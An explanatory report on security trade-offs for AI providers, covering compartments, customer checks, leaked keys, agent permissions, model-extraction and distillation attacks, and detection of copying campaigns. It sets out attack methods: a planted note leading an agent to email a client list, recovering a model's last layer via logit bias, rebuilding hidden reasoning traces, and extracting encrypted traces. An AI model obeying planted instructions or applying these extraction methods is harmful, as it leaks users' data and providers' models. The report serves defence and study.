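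TechRadar's *OpenAI is reportedly upping security following rumored foreign threats* describes restrictions reported in 2025, after the Chinese company DeepSeek released a competing model. OpenAI limited sensitive projects to selected employees, as it had done with its o1 model, which only approved staff could discuss in shared offices. It also kept some technology on offline computers, installed fingerprint scanners and blocked outside connections unless someone approved them. OpenAI did not answer TechRadar's questions, and the article doesn't compare how fast teams worked before and after the restrictions, so any claim about whether they slowed research is anecdotal.

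Even a small slowdown would matter over time. According to Brass-Gershovich and colleagues, better methods halved the computing power needed for a given level of performance about every eight months between 2012 and 2023. If compartments slowed that progress by a tenth, the laboratory would need 11% more computing power after one year than it otherwise would, and 37% more after three years. A rival that stole a full year of the laboratory's ideas would need almost two thirds less computing power. Whether the compartments are worthwhile therefore depends on how likely such a theft is and how much of it they would prevent, and nobody has good figures for either.

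A laboratory could collect better evidence by introducing compartments in some teams first. It could then compare how long each team takes to go from proposal to finished experiment, and how often teams unknowingly repeat each other's work.

### Checks on customers

Customers can't access a model's weights, but they can copy its behaviour or put it to dangerous use, so providers check their identities. In 2025 OpenAI began requiring organisations to verify themselves with a government identity document from a supported country before using some of its advanced models through the API. This stops people from opening many accounts under invented names, but it also excludes honest developers from unsupported countries and deters people who don't want to share their identity documents with a company.

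Regional blocks are cruder, because a provider that judges location by internet address will refuse a legitimate customer who is travelling and accept a forbidden one who connects through another country. In September 2025, Anthropic's *Updating restrictions of sales to unsupported regions* also barred companies more than half owned by businesses from places it doesn't serve, such as China, wherever those companies are based. A Chinese firm's subsidiary in Singapore therefore loses access even if its work is harmless. Anthropic intends that exclusion, so a count of mistakes would not include it.

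Rate limits restrict how much each customer can use the model. For SL3, RAND gives an example of 100 tokens per second for each set of credentials. At that rate, a bank that wanted to reassess 20,000 borrowers overnight, with a 300-token answer for each, would have to wait almost 17 hours for the six million tokens. A competitor collecting the same amount of text for distillation would need as long with one account, but it can speed up by spreading its questions over a network of fraudulent accounts. The bank uses its real name, so it has to wait. The company can shorten such waits by agreeing a higher limit with each bank for planned work.

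Providers release models with the most sensitive abilities in stages. R&D World's *Why Washington wants a 30-day look at frontier AI before it ships* (2026) describes how Anthropic gave Claude Mythos, a model that is very good at finding software flaws, to roughly 50 partners in April 2026. OpenAI similarly restricted GPT-5.5-Cyber and GPT-Rosalind, a model for the life sciences. In June the US government issued an order asking developers to let it examine the most capable models for up to 30 days before they give them to other trusted partners. The review is officially voluntary, but it can delay access by a month.

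The partners' results indicate how much everyone else loses under such a restriction. With Mythos, Mozilla fixed 271 vulnerabilities in one version of its Firefox browser, more than ten times as many as an earlier Claude model had found. Cloudflare, which runs internet infrastructure, found 2,000 bugs. Volunteers who maintain small but widely used programs could have benefited in the same way, but most had no access. Attackers without access could not use the model to find the same flaws first, which was the reason for the restriction.

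A provider can also keep the model public and relax its safeguards for selected users. Anthropic exempts some customers from filters that block questions related to weapons. It vets these customers by hand, checking whether the organisation is legitimate, how well it protects information and whether it has followed the rules in the past. Anthropic also requires an existing relationship with the customer. A new laboratory has no record of good behaviour, so it may be refused even if its vaccine project is genuine.

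Nobody seems to have published how many honest customers these checks exclude. A provider could estimate part of the number by investigating a random sample of the applicants it refused. If 30 of 200 were legitimate, about 15% of its refusals would be mistakes. This estimate would still omit honest customers who saw the requirements and never applied.

### Two cases of leaked keys

An API key is a long password that a program sends with each request. Anyone who copies it can usually act as its owner, and multi-factor login doesn't help, because the program sends only the key.

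Microsoft sued a group it calls Storm-2139, which had used customers' credentials on a large scale to reach AI services, including Microsoft's own. *Disrupting a global cybercrime network abusing generative AI* (2025) describes how the group collected the credentials from public sources, altered what the services could do and resold access, with instructions for making abusive images. The customers could have prevented much of this by keeping their credentials out of public code and replacing them often. Microsoft could also accept credentials only from their owner's usual network, although that would lock out some customers when they moved to a new server.

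The other case involved private models. Brian Krebs reported in *xAI Dev Leaks API Key for Private SpaceX, Tesla LLMs* (2025) that an employee of Elon Musk's company xAI had put a key on GitHub, a public site for sharing code. The key gave access to unreleased models and to others apparently built to work with SpaceX and Tesla data. A security firm warned the employee on 2 March, but the key still worked on 30 April. Krebs did not report that an outsider had used it. A key that expired after a day would have prevented the two-month exposure, and separate keys for each model would have limited what the leak exposed. Encrypting the weights would not have helped in either case.

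### Permissions for AI agents

An AI agent needs its own permissions because it can read files, send messages and run programs. It is also easier to mislead than ordinary software. *Trustworthy Agentic AI* (Mostafavi, 2026) attributes this to the agent receiving both its instructions and its data as ordinary language. For example, a borrower could write in the notes to its accounts that the reader should email the whole client list to a certain address. An agent that mistakes this for an instruction may comply if it has access to both the list and an email program.

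Least privilege limits the damage even when the agent is fooled. The credit-analysis company could let its agent open only the accounts of the borrower in question and give it no email program. The agent then can't send the list anywhere, but it also can't do legitimate work such as comparing the borrower with similar firms or asking the bank for a missing page.

An AI agent should have no more access than the person using it. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues warn that a coding assistant that can search all of an organisation's code may reveal one team's secrets to another. Thiergart and colleagues treat the AI model itself as a possible insider threat. In their design, models that carry out research experiments work in confined areas, away from the machines that hold the most valuable weights.

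Fixed permissions are a blunt tool, because the same agent may need email for one task and not for the next. Debenedetti, Shumailov and colleagues (2025) describe a more flexible design, called CaMeL, in *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design*. It works in three steps:

1. One language model sees only the user's request and writes a short program for carrying it out. It never reads the documents, so text planted in them can't change the plan.
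2. A second model reads the documents and extracts what the program needs, such as a date or an address. It can't use any tools.
3. Ordinary software runs the program and keeps track of where each piece of data came from. Before every action it checks a set of rules, for example that figures from a bank's confidential file may go only to that bank.

AgentDojo is a collection of test tasks for assistants that handle things like email, banking and travel bookings. With CaMeL, the agent completed 77% of the tasks with its security guarantees in place, compared with 84% for an undefended agent. The difference is about one in twelve of the tasks the undefended agent completed. CaMeL has particular trouble when the plan depends on a document's contents. If a user asks the agent to do whatever a colleague's email requests, the first model can't write the program, because it isn't allowed to read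 the email.

CaMeL restricts what a successful deception can achieve, so unlike a filter, it doesn't have to recognise an attack. But its guarantees cover only the agent's actions and the movement of data. A borrower's planted text could still cause the second model to summarise weak accounts as strong ones, and the bank would receive that misleading answer through a permitted channel.

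## Limiting what a model's answers give away

A bank that passes the credit-analysis company's identity checks can send questions and read the answers. A competitor with an account can do the same, then use the answers to train its own model. The company can make its answers less useful for copying by omitting or changing information, but honest banks will usually get those altered answers too.

### How queries copy a model

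An attacker who trains a copy on a model's answers can use the first answers to choose more informative questions, which reduces the number of queries needed (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2025, *A Systematic Survey of Model Extraction Attacks and Defenses*).

An attacker learns more from each query when the model returns probabilities as well as labels. The label "no default" shows only which side of the model's decision boundary a borrower falls on. A 49% probability of default also shows that the borrower is very close to the boundary, so the attacker learns roughly where it is.

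Exact probabilities can even reveal some of the weights. At each step, a language model gives every token in its vocabulary a score and turns the scores into probabilities. If *h* is the list of *d* numbers that enters the last layer, and *W* is that layer's table of weights, the scores are

*z* = *Wh*

A vocabulary might have 50,000 tokens while *d* is only 1,000 or 2,000, so every list of 50,000 scores is a combination of the same *d* columns of *W*. Once an attacker has collected *d* different lists, every further list is a combination of those, which reveals *d*. The lists also determine *W*, apart from an unknown change of coordinates *A* that leaves the scores unchanged, because (*WA*)(*A*⁻¹*h*) = *Wh*.

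Carlini, Paleka and colleagues used this method in *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model* (2024) to recover the last layer of two older OpenAI models for under $20. An attacker couldn't run a model from that layer alone. The API showed probabilities for only a few top tokens, but customers could raise any token's score with a feature called logit bias, so the researchers could bring each token into view in turn. OpenAI then stopped customers from combining logit bias with token probabilities in this way, so honest developers lost a convenient way to steer a model's word choice and see its probabilities in the same request.

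Distilling a language model requires only the text it produces, not its probabilities. CNAS (2026), a US research institute, explains that someone copying a model can use its outputs for both fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, in which a student model is scored on each attempt at a task. Even a small collection of outputs can be useful. Mediafax's *China își antrenează modelele AI cu răspunsurile ChatGPT*, which summarises a Reuters investigation, describes a 2024 study at Shanghai Jiao Tong University. The researchers selected about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1 model, turned them into 10,750 examples in two languages and used these to train a model with 72 billion weights.

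### Rounding, hiding and altering probabilities

The simplest defence is to round probabilities. If the company rounds to the nearest ten percentage points, borrowers with default risks of 6% and 14% both show as 10%. This doesn't affect a bank that only wants a yes-or-no answer, but a bank that sets interest rates by risk would charge both borrowers the same. Hiding probabilities altogether also prevents the bank from identifying uncertain cases for a person to review.

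A provider can instead return probabilities that it has altered to mislead a copier. Cheng, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *MISLEADER*, compared several such methods on image classifiers. Their attackers had no real training images and generated millions of artificial ones to use as queries. These are results for CIFAR-10:

| Defence | Accuracy for honest users | Accuracy of copy trained on probabilities | Accuracy of copy trained on labels |
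|---|---|---|---|
| None | 94.91% | 87.36% | 84.67% |
| Random changes | 93.98% | 84.28% | 84.02% |
| GRAD: changes chosen to misdirect the copy's training | 94.65% | 79.33% | 84.28% |
| ACT: the strongest earlier method here | 94.31% | 46.57% | 73.93% |
| MISLEADER | 95.46% | 40.70% | 71.04% |

The first row shows that hiding probabilities gives little protection by itself. The copy trained on labels was only 2.7 points worse, although its attacker used a different method and sent 8 million queries instead of 20 million. Simple alterations to the probabilities fail against an attacker who uses only labels, because they rarely change the most likely label.

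The last column is also the better guide when the API returns probabilities, because an attacker can ignore them and use only the labels. In that case, MISLEADER reduces the copy's accuracy to about 71%, rather than 41%.

The six earlier methods in the comparison reduced accuracy for honest users by 0.3 to 0.9 points. This can understate the harm to users who rely on the probabilities, because accuracy measures only whether the top label is right. Cheng and colleagues let the simpler methods change the probabilities by a total of up to 1.0. Within that limit, a provider could change a borrower's probability of default from 10% to 49%, and the probability of repayment from 90% to 51%. The label would still be "no default", so measured accuracy would not change, but a bank that relied on the probabilities might refuse a good loan.

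MISLEADER replaces the original model with three smaller ones of different designs and averages their outputs. Each is trained to match the original's outputs on ordinary images and to differ from a simulated copy's outputs on cropped, recoloured or distorted ones. Accuracy rose by 0.55 points, which Cheng and colleagues attribute to combining several models. Three models trained in the same way but without the defence would be a better comparison, and they might score higher still, so the gain doesn't show that the defence leaves accuracy intact. The experiments cover only image classifiers, and the researchers leave attackers who adapt to the defence for future work.

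### Decoys, markers and dearer queries

A provider can also waste a copier's queries. Dai and Dong (2026), in *Let Them Steal*, prepared 1,500 decoys for each subject. These were true but useless facts, such as obsolete medical theories, and each was linked to three others. Their system checks for long questions, words such as "define" and "explain", and sustained activity. When a session looks suspicious, the system adds a sentence mentioning one of the decoys to the normal answer. A copier whose software automatically asks about every new term then follows the links from one decoy to the next.

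With 500 queries to GPT-4.1, this lowered the average agreement between copy and original from 44.0% to 37.8% across five medical, financial and legal tests. The detector flagged none of 8,242 ordinary test questions, but these were single exam questions. Some heavy but legitimate users scored close to the threshold of 0.6, with 95% of their scores at or below 0.57. Lowering the threshold to 0.4 flagged 4.2% of ordinary questions. A bank flagged by mistake would still get the right answer, followed by an irrelevant remark.

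The decoys work best against copiers who base each query on the previous answer. They have almost no effect on a copier who works through a fixed list of queries, which is an easy way to collect training data. Splitting the queries among 20 sessions also reduced the effect from about 8 points to 1.1 (standard deviation 1.4).

Dai and Dong also estimated how much other defences reduce accuracy for honest users. The reduction was 2.1% for altering outputs and 4.8% for one kind of watermark, a hidden statistical marker in the text. A watermark doesn't prevent copying but can help the provider prove later that a rival trained on its outputs. Altering outputs sometimes helped the copier. On one financial test, it raised the copy's agreement with the original model from 28.4% to 33.7%.

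Raising prices affects every customer, and so does requiring proof of work, in which the customer's computer has to solve a puzzle before it receives an answer. *How to Steal Reasoning Without Reasoning Traces* (Zhang, Morris and Shmatikov, 2026) describes an experiment in which 10,000 queries to OpenAI's GPT-5.4 mini cost $173. A tenfold price rise would bring that to $1,730, which a rival laboratory could easily afford. For a bank that assessed 20,000 borrowers every night at the same original price per query, the rise would increase the nightly bill from about $350 to $3,500.

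Copiers may not pay the official price. Lawfare reports that unauthorised resellers in China offer access to Anthropic's Claude at 70% to 90% below official prices, partly by collecting free sign-up credits. If the official price rose tenfold, a reseller offering a 90% discount would still charge only the old official price.

### Rebuilding reasoning from answers

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google hide their models' full reasoning traces and show at most a summary. A trace is valuable to a copier because it shows the student model how to reach an answer, not just what the answer is. Zhang and colleagues tested whether hiding it is enough in a study first released in March 2026. Their attack, called trace inversion, has three steps:

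1. The attacker collects answers and full reasoning traces from an open model and has another model summarise the traces. A third model then learns to rebuild each trace from the question, the answer and the summary.
2. The attacker sends new questions to the target and collects its answers and summaries. The third model writes a plausible trace for each one.
3. The student model trains on the questions, rebuilt traces and answers.

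The rebuilt reasoning doesn't have to match what the target really wrote. It only has to lead sensibly to the answer.

The researchers attacked GPT-5.4 mini with 10,000 questions, using DeepSeek-R1 as the open model. The student was Qwen2.5-7B, an open model with seven billion weights. The table gives the student's scores on competition mathematics (MATH500), science and mathematics problems (JEEBench) and programming (LiveCodeBench).

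| What the student trained on | MATH500 | JEEBench | LiveCodeBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing further | 71.2% | 28.3% | 28.9% |
| GPT-5.4 mini's answers | 68.4% | 27.6% | 0.8% |
| Its answers and summaries | 19.8% | 1.6% | 0.0% |
| Its answers with rebuilt reasoning | 76.0% | 43.7% | 28.9% |
| The same, rebuilt without summaries | 71.8% | 41.6% | 27.7% |
| DeepSeek-R1's own reasoning and answers | 72.2% | 43.7% | 33.2% |

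Training a student model on rebuilt reasoning raised its MATH500 score from 68.4% to 76.0% and its JEEBench score from 27.6% to 43.7%, compared with training on answers alone. Training directly on the visible output made the student worse, so hiding the reasoning traces does stop a copier who uses that output as it is.

The last row weakens the result, because the attacker could have done as well on JEEBench, and better on programming, by training on DeepSeek-R1's traces without querying GPT-5.4 mini. Zhang and colleagues expect the attack to matter most when the target is much stronger than any model whose traces the attacker can read. To test a weaker starting point, they replaced DeepSeek-R1 with a version with only 1.5 billion weights. Training on the rebuilt reasoning then gave the student 73.2% on MATH500 and 31.6% on JEEBench, well above the 63.2% and 19.7% from training on the small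 model's own traces. But the student had already scored 71.2% and 28.3% before any training, so the attack improved it by only two or three points.

In another experiment, the researchers made DeepSeek-R1 the target, treated its reasoning traces as hidden, and again used the small model to learn how to rebuild them. Training on the rebuilt traces raised the student's JEEBench score from 28.3% to 36.3%, compared with 43.7% when it trained on the real ones. Hiding the reasoning therefore removed roughly half of the copier's gain on that test.

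Removing the summaries as well would have reduced the scores in the main experiment by 4.2 points on MATH500 and 2.1 on JEEBench. Honest users would have lost their only account of how the model reached its answer.

### Recovering the hidden reasoning itself

A provider also has to keep the hidden trace secret between requests. The model may need its earlier reasoning for the next question, and storing every customer's traces is expensive. Providers therefore encrypted each trace and sent it to the customer, whose software returned it with the next request.

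In August 2026, *Stealing Reasoning Traces from Proprietary LLM APIs* (Panfilov, Schmotz and colleagues, 2026) reported that these encrypted traces also worked outside the conversations that had produced them. The researchers got models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google to reveal the contents of their own providers' traces. They could not compare the recovered text with the original traces, but its length closely matched the length that each provider had billed. After the researchers told the providers, the same attacks stopped working. According to Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI says actors linked to China-based Moonshot AI spearheaded a campaign*, OpenAI confirmed the weakness and said that nobody had broken the encryption itself.

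The weakness also exposed honest users, who sometimes publish records of their work with AI agents. Panfilov and colleagues examined 6,708 public sessions and found sensitive information in the hidden reasoning of 4.9% of them. They recovered 62 API keys and 33 passwords, among other things, from real users' sessions. Some of the private information appeared nowhere in the visible conversation, perhaps because the user had deleted it before publishing. Because only the provider could read the hidden reasoning, the user would have had to delete all of it to remove that information.

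The remedies reduce adaptability. If the provider keeps all the traces on its own servers, it has to pay for storage and run a more complicated API. If it ties each trace to one conversation, as OpenAI chose to do, developers lose some freedom to edit a conversation or continue it with another model. According to OKDIARIO's *OpenAI dice que intentan copiar el razonamiento interno de sus modelos*, editing an earlier message in GPT-6.2 makes the system discard all the reasoning that followed. A developer who corrects a typo in an early message of a long task may therefore have to wait while the model redoes part of its work.

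### OpenAI's tests of its new safeguards

In November 2026, OpenAI's *Combatting adversarial distillation* described several layers of protection. OpenAI trains the model to refuse requests for its hidden reasoning, and separate classifiers check inputs and outputs for attempts to extract it. OpenAI tested these safeguards by using six models to run automated attacks that adapted to the system's responses.

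| Reasoning the attacker wanted | GPT-6 Astra, original safeguards | GPT-6.2 Astra, new safeguards |
|---|---|---|
| From an earlier request | 54.0% | 0.2% |
| From the current request | 22.9% | 0.9% |

At these average rates, an attacker would now need five million attempts to get 10,000 traces from earlier requests, up from about 18,500. That many attempts would be expensive and easier to notice.

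These are OpenAI's own tests, and a new kind of attack might succeed more often. The systems compared differ in both model and safeguards, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of either. The success rates also don't measure how often the new system refuses legitimate requests for an explanation.

OpenAI also studied how much exact reasoning traces help someone copy a model. It trained two versions of the same student model on a stronger model's work in programming and defensive cybersecurity. One version was trained on the exact reasoning, the other only on what customers normally see, including summaries. After fine-tuning, the version trained on exact traces generally did better on cybersecurity tests. After further training by reinforcement learning, it stayed ahead only when both versions could use the most computing power tested for answering. With less, the other version did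 better, according to OKDIARIO.

OpenAI concludes that protecting the traces may limit the spread of dangerous cyber skills. The result also suggests that a copier who can afford further training loses less from not having the traces. In October, The Indian Express's *DeepSeek, Moonshot used OpenAI’s GPT-6 Astra to train latest models* relayed a report that the two Chinese developers had relied heavily on GPT-6 Astra's outputs. This doesn't prove that visible answers alone were enough, since more than half of OpenAI's test attacks on the model had recovered earlier reasoning.

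### Checking an answer without its reasoning

Hiding a model's reasoning makes it harder for users to find out why an answer is wrong. An accuracy test would not show this loss, because the answer stays the same. Suppose a model calls a healthy borrower insolvent because it read a debt of £40,000 as £40 million. The full trace would probably contain the wrong figure, and an analyst could find it with a search. From a summary, the analyst might learn only that the model compared debts with assets.

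Zhang and colleagues estimate that GPT-5.4 mini's reasoning is typically about four times as long as its summaries, so the summaries leave out about three quarters of the text. A summary can also be wrong. In one of their examples, a problem asks for a number *k* that makes *k***a** + **b** parallel to another vector. The model answers correctly, but the summary describes the first step as computing "*k* as *a* + *b*", which makes no sense and would lead a reader who relied on it to look for an error that the model never made.

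Customers also pay for reasoning tokens that they can't read. If a bill doubles, a developer can see that the model wrote more but not whether it repeated itself or was given a harder problem. The full text might not always help, though, because some of the GPT-5 reasoning that Panfilov and colleagues recovered was so garbled that a person could barely follow it.

The credit-analysis company could show full traces to banks that have signed a contract and need to justify their lending decisions, and give summaries to new customers. It could also have the model list the figures it used and where each appears in the accounts. A bank could check that list in minutes, but the list would still give some help to someone trying to copy the model, and it wouldn't guarantee that the model had reached its verdict from those figures.

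### Secretly altered answers

A provider that suspects a customer of copying its model can close the account, but this alerts the copier, who can then open another. In September 2026, the US agencies NSA, CISA and FBI advised AI companies, in *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies*, to subtly alter their responses to suspected copiers. Help Net Security's *Chinese AI firms are siphoning capabilities from American models, CISA warns* (2026) lists changes including shallower reasoning, inconsistent style and a secret switch to a weaker model.

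The case for changing answers secretly is that a rival who discovers the changes only after training may have to discard the data and start again, wasting time and money. A provider can also limit the changes to a few accounts, so other customers get normal answers.

But a careful copier may notice such countermeasures. The same agencies say that Chinese companies already use quality checks to detect them. *The Distillation Game* (2026) tested defences that alter a model's output by training student models that concentrate on the most valuable examples. These students recovered substantially more mathematical ability than ordinary tests had suggested.

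The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, warns that every method it lists for extracting a model's reasoning also has harmless uses. For example, a bank that asks for detailed explanations of thousands of loans could appear to be copying the model. Suppose that 20 of 10,000 accounts belong to copiers, and that a detector catches 18 of them but also flags 0.5% of the honest accounts. It would flag about 50 honest accounts, nearly three quarters of all the accounts it flags.

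If the provider blocked those 50 customers, they would complain, and the provider could correct its mistakes. If it secretly gave them a weaker model, they might approve bad loans or reject sound businesses without knowing that anything had changed. The provider would receive fewer complaints, so its detector would seem more accurate than it was. Hsiao (2026), in *US security agencies tell AI firms to degrade answers*, reports that the agencies intend the secret changes for requests judged malicious with high confidence. Requiring more confidence would protect more honest customers but let more copiers through.

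Changing an answer's style or giving a different but valid line of reasoning still leaves the bank with a correct answer, but using a weaker model or shallower reasoning can make the answer wrong. Because the service influences lending, the credit-analysis company should keep every verdict as accurate as it can. It can instead openly withhold explanations from a suspicious account, or slow the account down, until the customer has proved who it is and what it is doing.

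## Monitoring use to detect copying and stolen access

The credit-analysis company has to identify suspicious customers before it can question them. Monitoring use can reveal copying or a stolen account without changing the model's weights, so its answers stay as accurate as before. But monitoring reduces utility because it takes computing power, blocks some honest customers by mistake, and requires records that customers would often prefer the company not to keep.

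### What a provider watches

A provider can see the text of each request, how many requests an account sends and when, how the customer pays, and which network address the requests come from. It can also look for links between accounts, such as a shared payment card.

A single request from someone copying a model usually looks harmless. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) gives the example of a prompt that asks Claude to act as an expert data analyst and support its findings with complete reasoning, which many honest customers might also write. The pattern becomes clear only when variations of the prompt arrive tens of thousands of times from hundreds of accounts, all aimed at the same narrow ability. In one campaign, the accounts also shared payment methods and sent identical patterns of traffic at coordinated times, which suggested that one operator was spreading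 the work among them.

A provider can find such groups by linking accounts that share a payment card, a network address or nearly identical prompts. A copier's accounts then form a cluster even if each sends very little. But forty analysts at one bank who share an office network and a company card also form a cluster. The links show only that the accounts probably have a common owner or middleman.

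The NSA, CISA and FBI advise AI companies to look for heavy use relative to the subscription, new accounts that go straight to the maximum, and traffic on the scale of a large business. A legitimate customer could match all three, such as a bank that submits 20,000 borrowers' records on the day it signs its contract.

Stolen access is easier to notice when the real owner has a long history of use. If a bank has sent questions about loans every weekday for two years, and its key suddenly sends programming tasks on a Sunday from another country, the AI provider can suspend the key and phone the bank. Without such checks, a thief can keep using a key for a long time. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes criminals who stole an organisation's API key and used it for about three weeks to attack other organisations.

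### The campaigns reported in 2026

In February 2026, Anthropic accused three Chinese laboratories of copying Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts and over 16 million exchanges. It attributed over 13 million of the exchanges to MiniMax, over 3.4 million to Moonshot AI and over 150,000 to DeepSeek. Anthropic detected MiniMax's campaign before MiniMax released the model it was training. When Anthropic released a new Claude model, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to it within 24 hours.

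Google reported a campaign against its Gemini model in the same month. The campaign used over 100,000 prompts to try to copy Gemini's reasoning in languages other than English, according to Computer Weekly's *US artificial intelligence developers accuse Chinese firms of stealing their data*.

Later campaigns were larger. In June, Anthropic told two US senators that people linked to Alibaba had held 28.8 million conversations with Claude in about six weeks, as the Taiwanese outlet 台灣產經新聞網 reported in *數萬假帳號發動「蒸餾攻擊」！OpenAI 與 Anthropic 齊防中企剽竊* (2026). By September, Anthropic had counted over 151 million exchanges by Alibaba between May and July and attributed campaigns to seven laboratories in all.

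OpenAI's case involved far fewer requests. Its *Disrupting a coordinated model-distillation campaign*, published on 30 September, describes an attempt to extract its models' hidden reasoning. The activity began at a low level on 1 July. On 24 and 25 July, more than 4,000 users sent 16,000 requests that fitted an extraction pattern. OpenAI then found related prompts from a cluster of more than 15,000 users and had stopped the campaign by 28 July, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI says it disrupted large-scale effort to copy its AI model capabilities*.

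Dividing the requests by the accounts shows why a limit on each account would have caught little of this:

| Campaign, as the provider described it | Accounts | Requests | Average per account |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, reported in February | about 24,000 | over 16 million | about 670 in total |
| Alibaba, 22 April to 5 June | about 25,000 | over 28.8 million | about 26 a day |
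| Xiaomi, 20 days in March and April | over 1,500 | over 400,000 | about 13 a day |
| Moonshot, ten days | 5,380 | almost 300,000 | about 6 a day |
| Extraction attempts on OpenAI, 24 and 25 July | over 4,000 | 16,000 | about 2 a day |

Some accounts were much busier than these averages. At its peak, Alibaba's campaign sent nearly 3 million requests a day from about 3,500 accounts, or roughly 860 per account. That is still a small fraction of what an honest bank would send if it reassessed 20,000 borrowers overnight.

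### The joint advisory

On 8 September 2026, the NSA, CISA and FBI accused six Chinese companies of copying American models on an industrial scale since at least late 2024. They named DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI, and described copying as the core of these companies' development strategy. They made three recommendations:

1. Detect unusual prompts, accounts, networks and behaviour, and act on them.
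2. Subtly alter the answers to suspected copiers.
3. Share intelligence among model developers, cloud providers and the services that resell access to several models.

The third recommendation addresses a gap in monitoring, because someone who splits a copying campaign evenly among four providers shows each one only a quarter of the activity. Anthropic's investigators had already confirmed some of their February findings with partners who saw the same people on their own platforms.

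However, nobody has settled how competitors should exchange such information. SecureWorld's *U.S. Agencies Call Out China's Industrial-Scale Distillation of Frontier AI Models* (2026) notes that the agencies did not specify who would organise the exchange or what legal protection the participants would have. Sharing also spreads mistakes. If one provider wrongly lists a bank as copying its model and three others act on the list, the bank loses access to all four.

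### How far outsiders could check the accusations

Anthropic says it identified the laboratories with high confidence from network addresses, technical details of the requests and, in some cases, partners' observations. It traced some accounts to individual DeepSeek researchers and matched others to the public profiles of senior Moonshot staff. For MiniMax, it compared the timing of the traffic with the company's published product plans. These methods are sensible, but Anthropic has not released the account records, so nobody outside the company can repeat the analysis.

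OpenAI disclosed less about the July activity. It attributed a "core cluster" to people associated with Moonshot but acknowledged that it didn't know whether all the operators belonged together. CyberScoop's *OpenAI reveals ‘novel’ encryption bypass used in distillation attack* (2026) reports that the company offered no technical evidence for the attribution and declined to share more "for security reasons". Tom's Hardware notes that OpenAI also didn't reveal how many attempts succeeded or how many of the users had links to Moonshot. Panfilov and colleagues had independently shown that the weakness existed, but their experiments could not show who else had used it.

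Providers have a good reason for this secrecy, since a copier who knows which signals exposed the accounts can change those signals. It also prevents outsiders from counting the mistakes.

The government advisory adds less independent support than the agencies' standing suggests. It repeats some of what Anthropic had already published, including MiniMax's 24-hour switch, and at least one passage contains an error. The agencies list GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 among the models that DeepSeek copied between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train R1 and V3. OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025 and Anthropic released Claude Sonnet 4.5 in September, so the dates and the list can't both be right. SecureWorld reports that the agencies present no direct evidence for their view that the Chinese government probably knew of the campaigns. The published figures also don't establish how much Chinese AI development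 as a whole depends on copying, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. Agencies Accuse Six Chinese AI Firms of Model Distillation* (2026).

In July, before OpenAI's accusation, Moonshot denied that it had made its Kimi K3 model by distillation. CyberScoop was still seeking the company's comment when it reported OpenAI's claim. The Chinese government rejected the accusations as a whole. A spokesperson for its Ministry of Commerce said they had no factual or legal basis, called distillation a normal practice that American companies also use on Chinese models, and threatened countermeasures if the US acts against Chinese firms (China's Ministry of Commerce, *Ministry of Commerce spokesperson responds to US cybersecurity advisory*, 2026). Foreign ministry spokesperson Mao Ning attributed China's progress to "high-level technological self-reliance" (Associated Press, 2026).

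The ministry's point about American companies has some support. Tom's Hardware's *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks* (2026) cites a report that the American company Thinking Machines used Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 to generate early training data. But Moonshot publishes that model's weights for others to use. Anthropic and OpenAI accuse the copiers of breaking their terms and hiding behind false accounts, and a general defence of distillation doesn't address those accusations.

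A company's nationality is also weak evidence that it is copying. OpenAI and Google confirmed in July that they were lawfully selling AI services to the Singapore subsidiaries of Alibaba, Baidu and Tencent, according to 台灣產經新聞網. When they monitor use, they therefore have to distinguish permitted customers from copiers that may belong to the same corporate group.

### Why a good detector can be wrong most of the time

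Honest accounts greatly outnumber fraudulent ones, so even a low error rate produces many false alarms. Let *p* be the share of accounts that are fraudulent, *r* the share of those that a detector catches, and *f* its false positive rate. Then

precision = *rp* / (*rp* + *f*(1 − *p*))

Suppose a provider has 10 million accounts, of which 24,000 are fraudulent (the number Anthropic reported in February), and its detector catches 90% of the fraudulent ones.

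| False positive rate | Fraudulent accounts flagged | Honest accounts flagged | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 21,600 | 99,760 | 18% |
| 0.1% | 21,600 | 9,976 | 68% |
| 0.01% | 21,600 | 998 | 96% |

If a provider automatically banned every flagged account, a false positive rate of 1% would make it shut out almost five honest customers for each copier it banned. At 0.1%, nearly a third of its bans would still be mistakes. For 99 bans in 100 to be right, the detector could flag only about one honest account in 46,000. The lower rows are also optimistic, because a provider usually reduces false alarms by requiring stronger evidence, which lets more copiers through.

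Having a person check every flag would prevent many wrongful bans, but at ten minutes each, the 121,360 flags in the first row would take over 20,000 hours, about a year's work for twelve people. Copying also continues during the review, and at the peak rate of Alibaba's campaign, a three-day wait would let the copier collect almost 9 million more answers.

A second test can greatly reduce the number of flagged accounts. Suppose the provider checks those accounts for shared payment details, and this test also catches 90% of copiers and wrongly flags 1% of honest accounts. That would leave 19,440 fraudulent accounts and 998 honest ones, a precision of 95%. These figures hold only if the two tests make unrelated mistakes. A large bank may look suspicious on both, because it sends many requests and pays for many accounts with one card.

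Reviewers can also judge a whole cluster of accounts at once. Anthropic tries to trace suspicious accounts to one organisation before acting, instead of banning them one by one. This can remove thousands of accounts with one careful decision, but a mistake affects just as many. In less certain cases, Anthropic can ask users to verify their identity and ban only those who fail, though this takes honest customers a few minutes and requires them to give up some privacy.

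The credit-analysis company has an easier task because it has few customers and knows them. If it serves 300 banks and one is copying the model, a detector with a 1% false positive rate will wrongly flag about three. Precision is only about 23%, but an employee can phone all the flagged banks in a morning. The company should use the detector to decide whom to call and reserve automatic suspension for clear cases, such as a key in use in two countries at once.

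### The cost of checking every exchange

Counting requests and comparing payment cards take very little computing power. Reading every conversation takes more, because a second model has to examine what the first one receives and writes.

The best public measurements come from Anthropic's constitutional classifiers, which developers train on examples generated from a written list of what is and isn't allowed. Anthropic built them to stop people from getting help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, so the results show the overhead of running a classifier on every exchange, but not how well a classifier can recognise copying.

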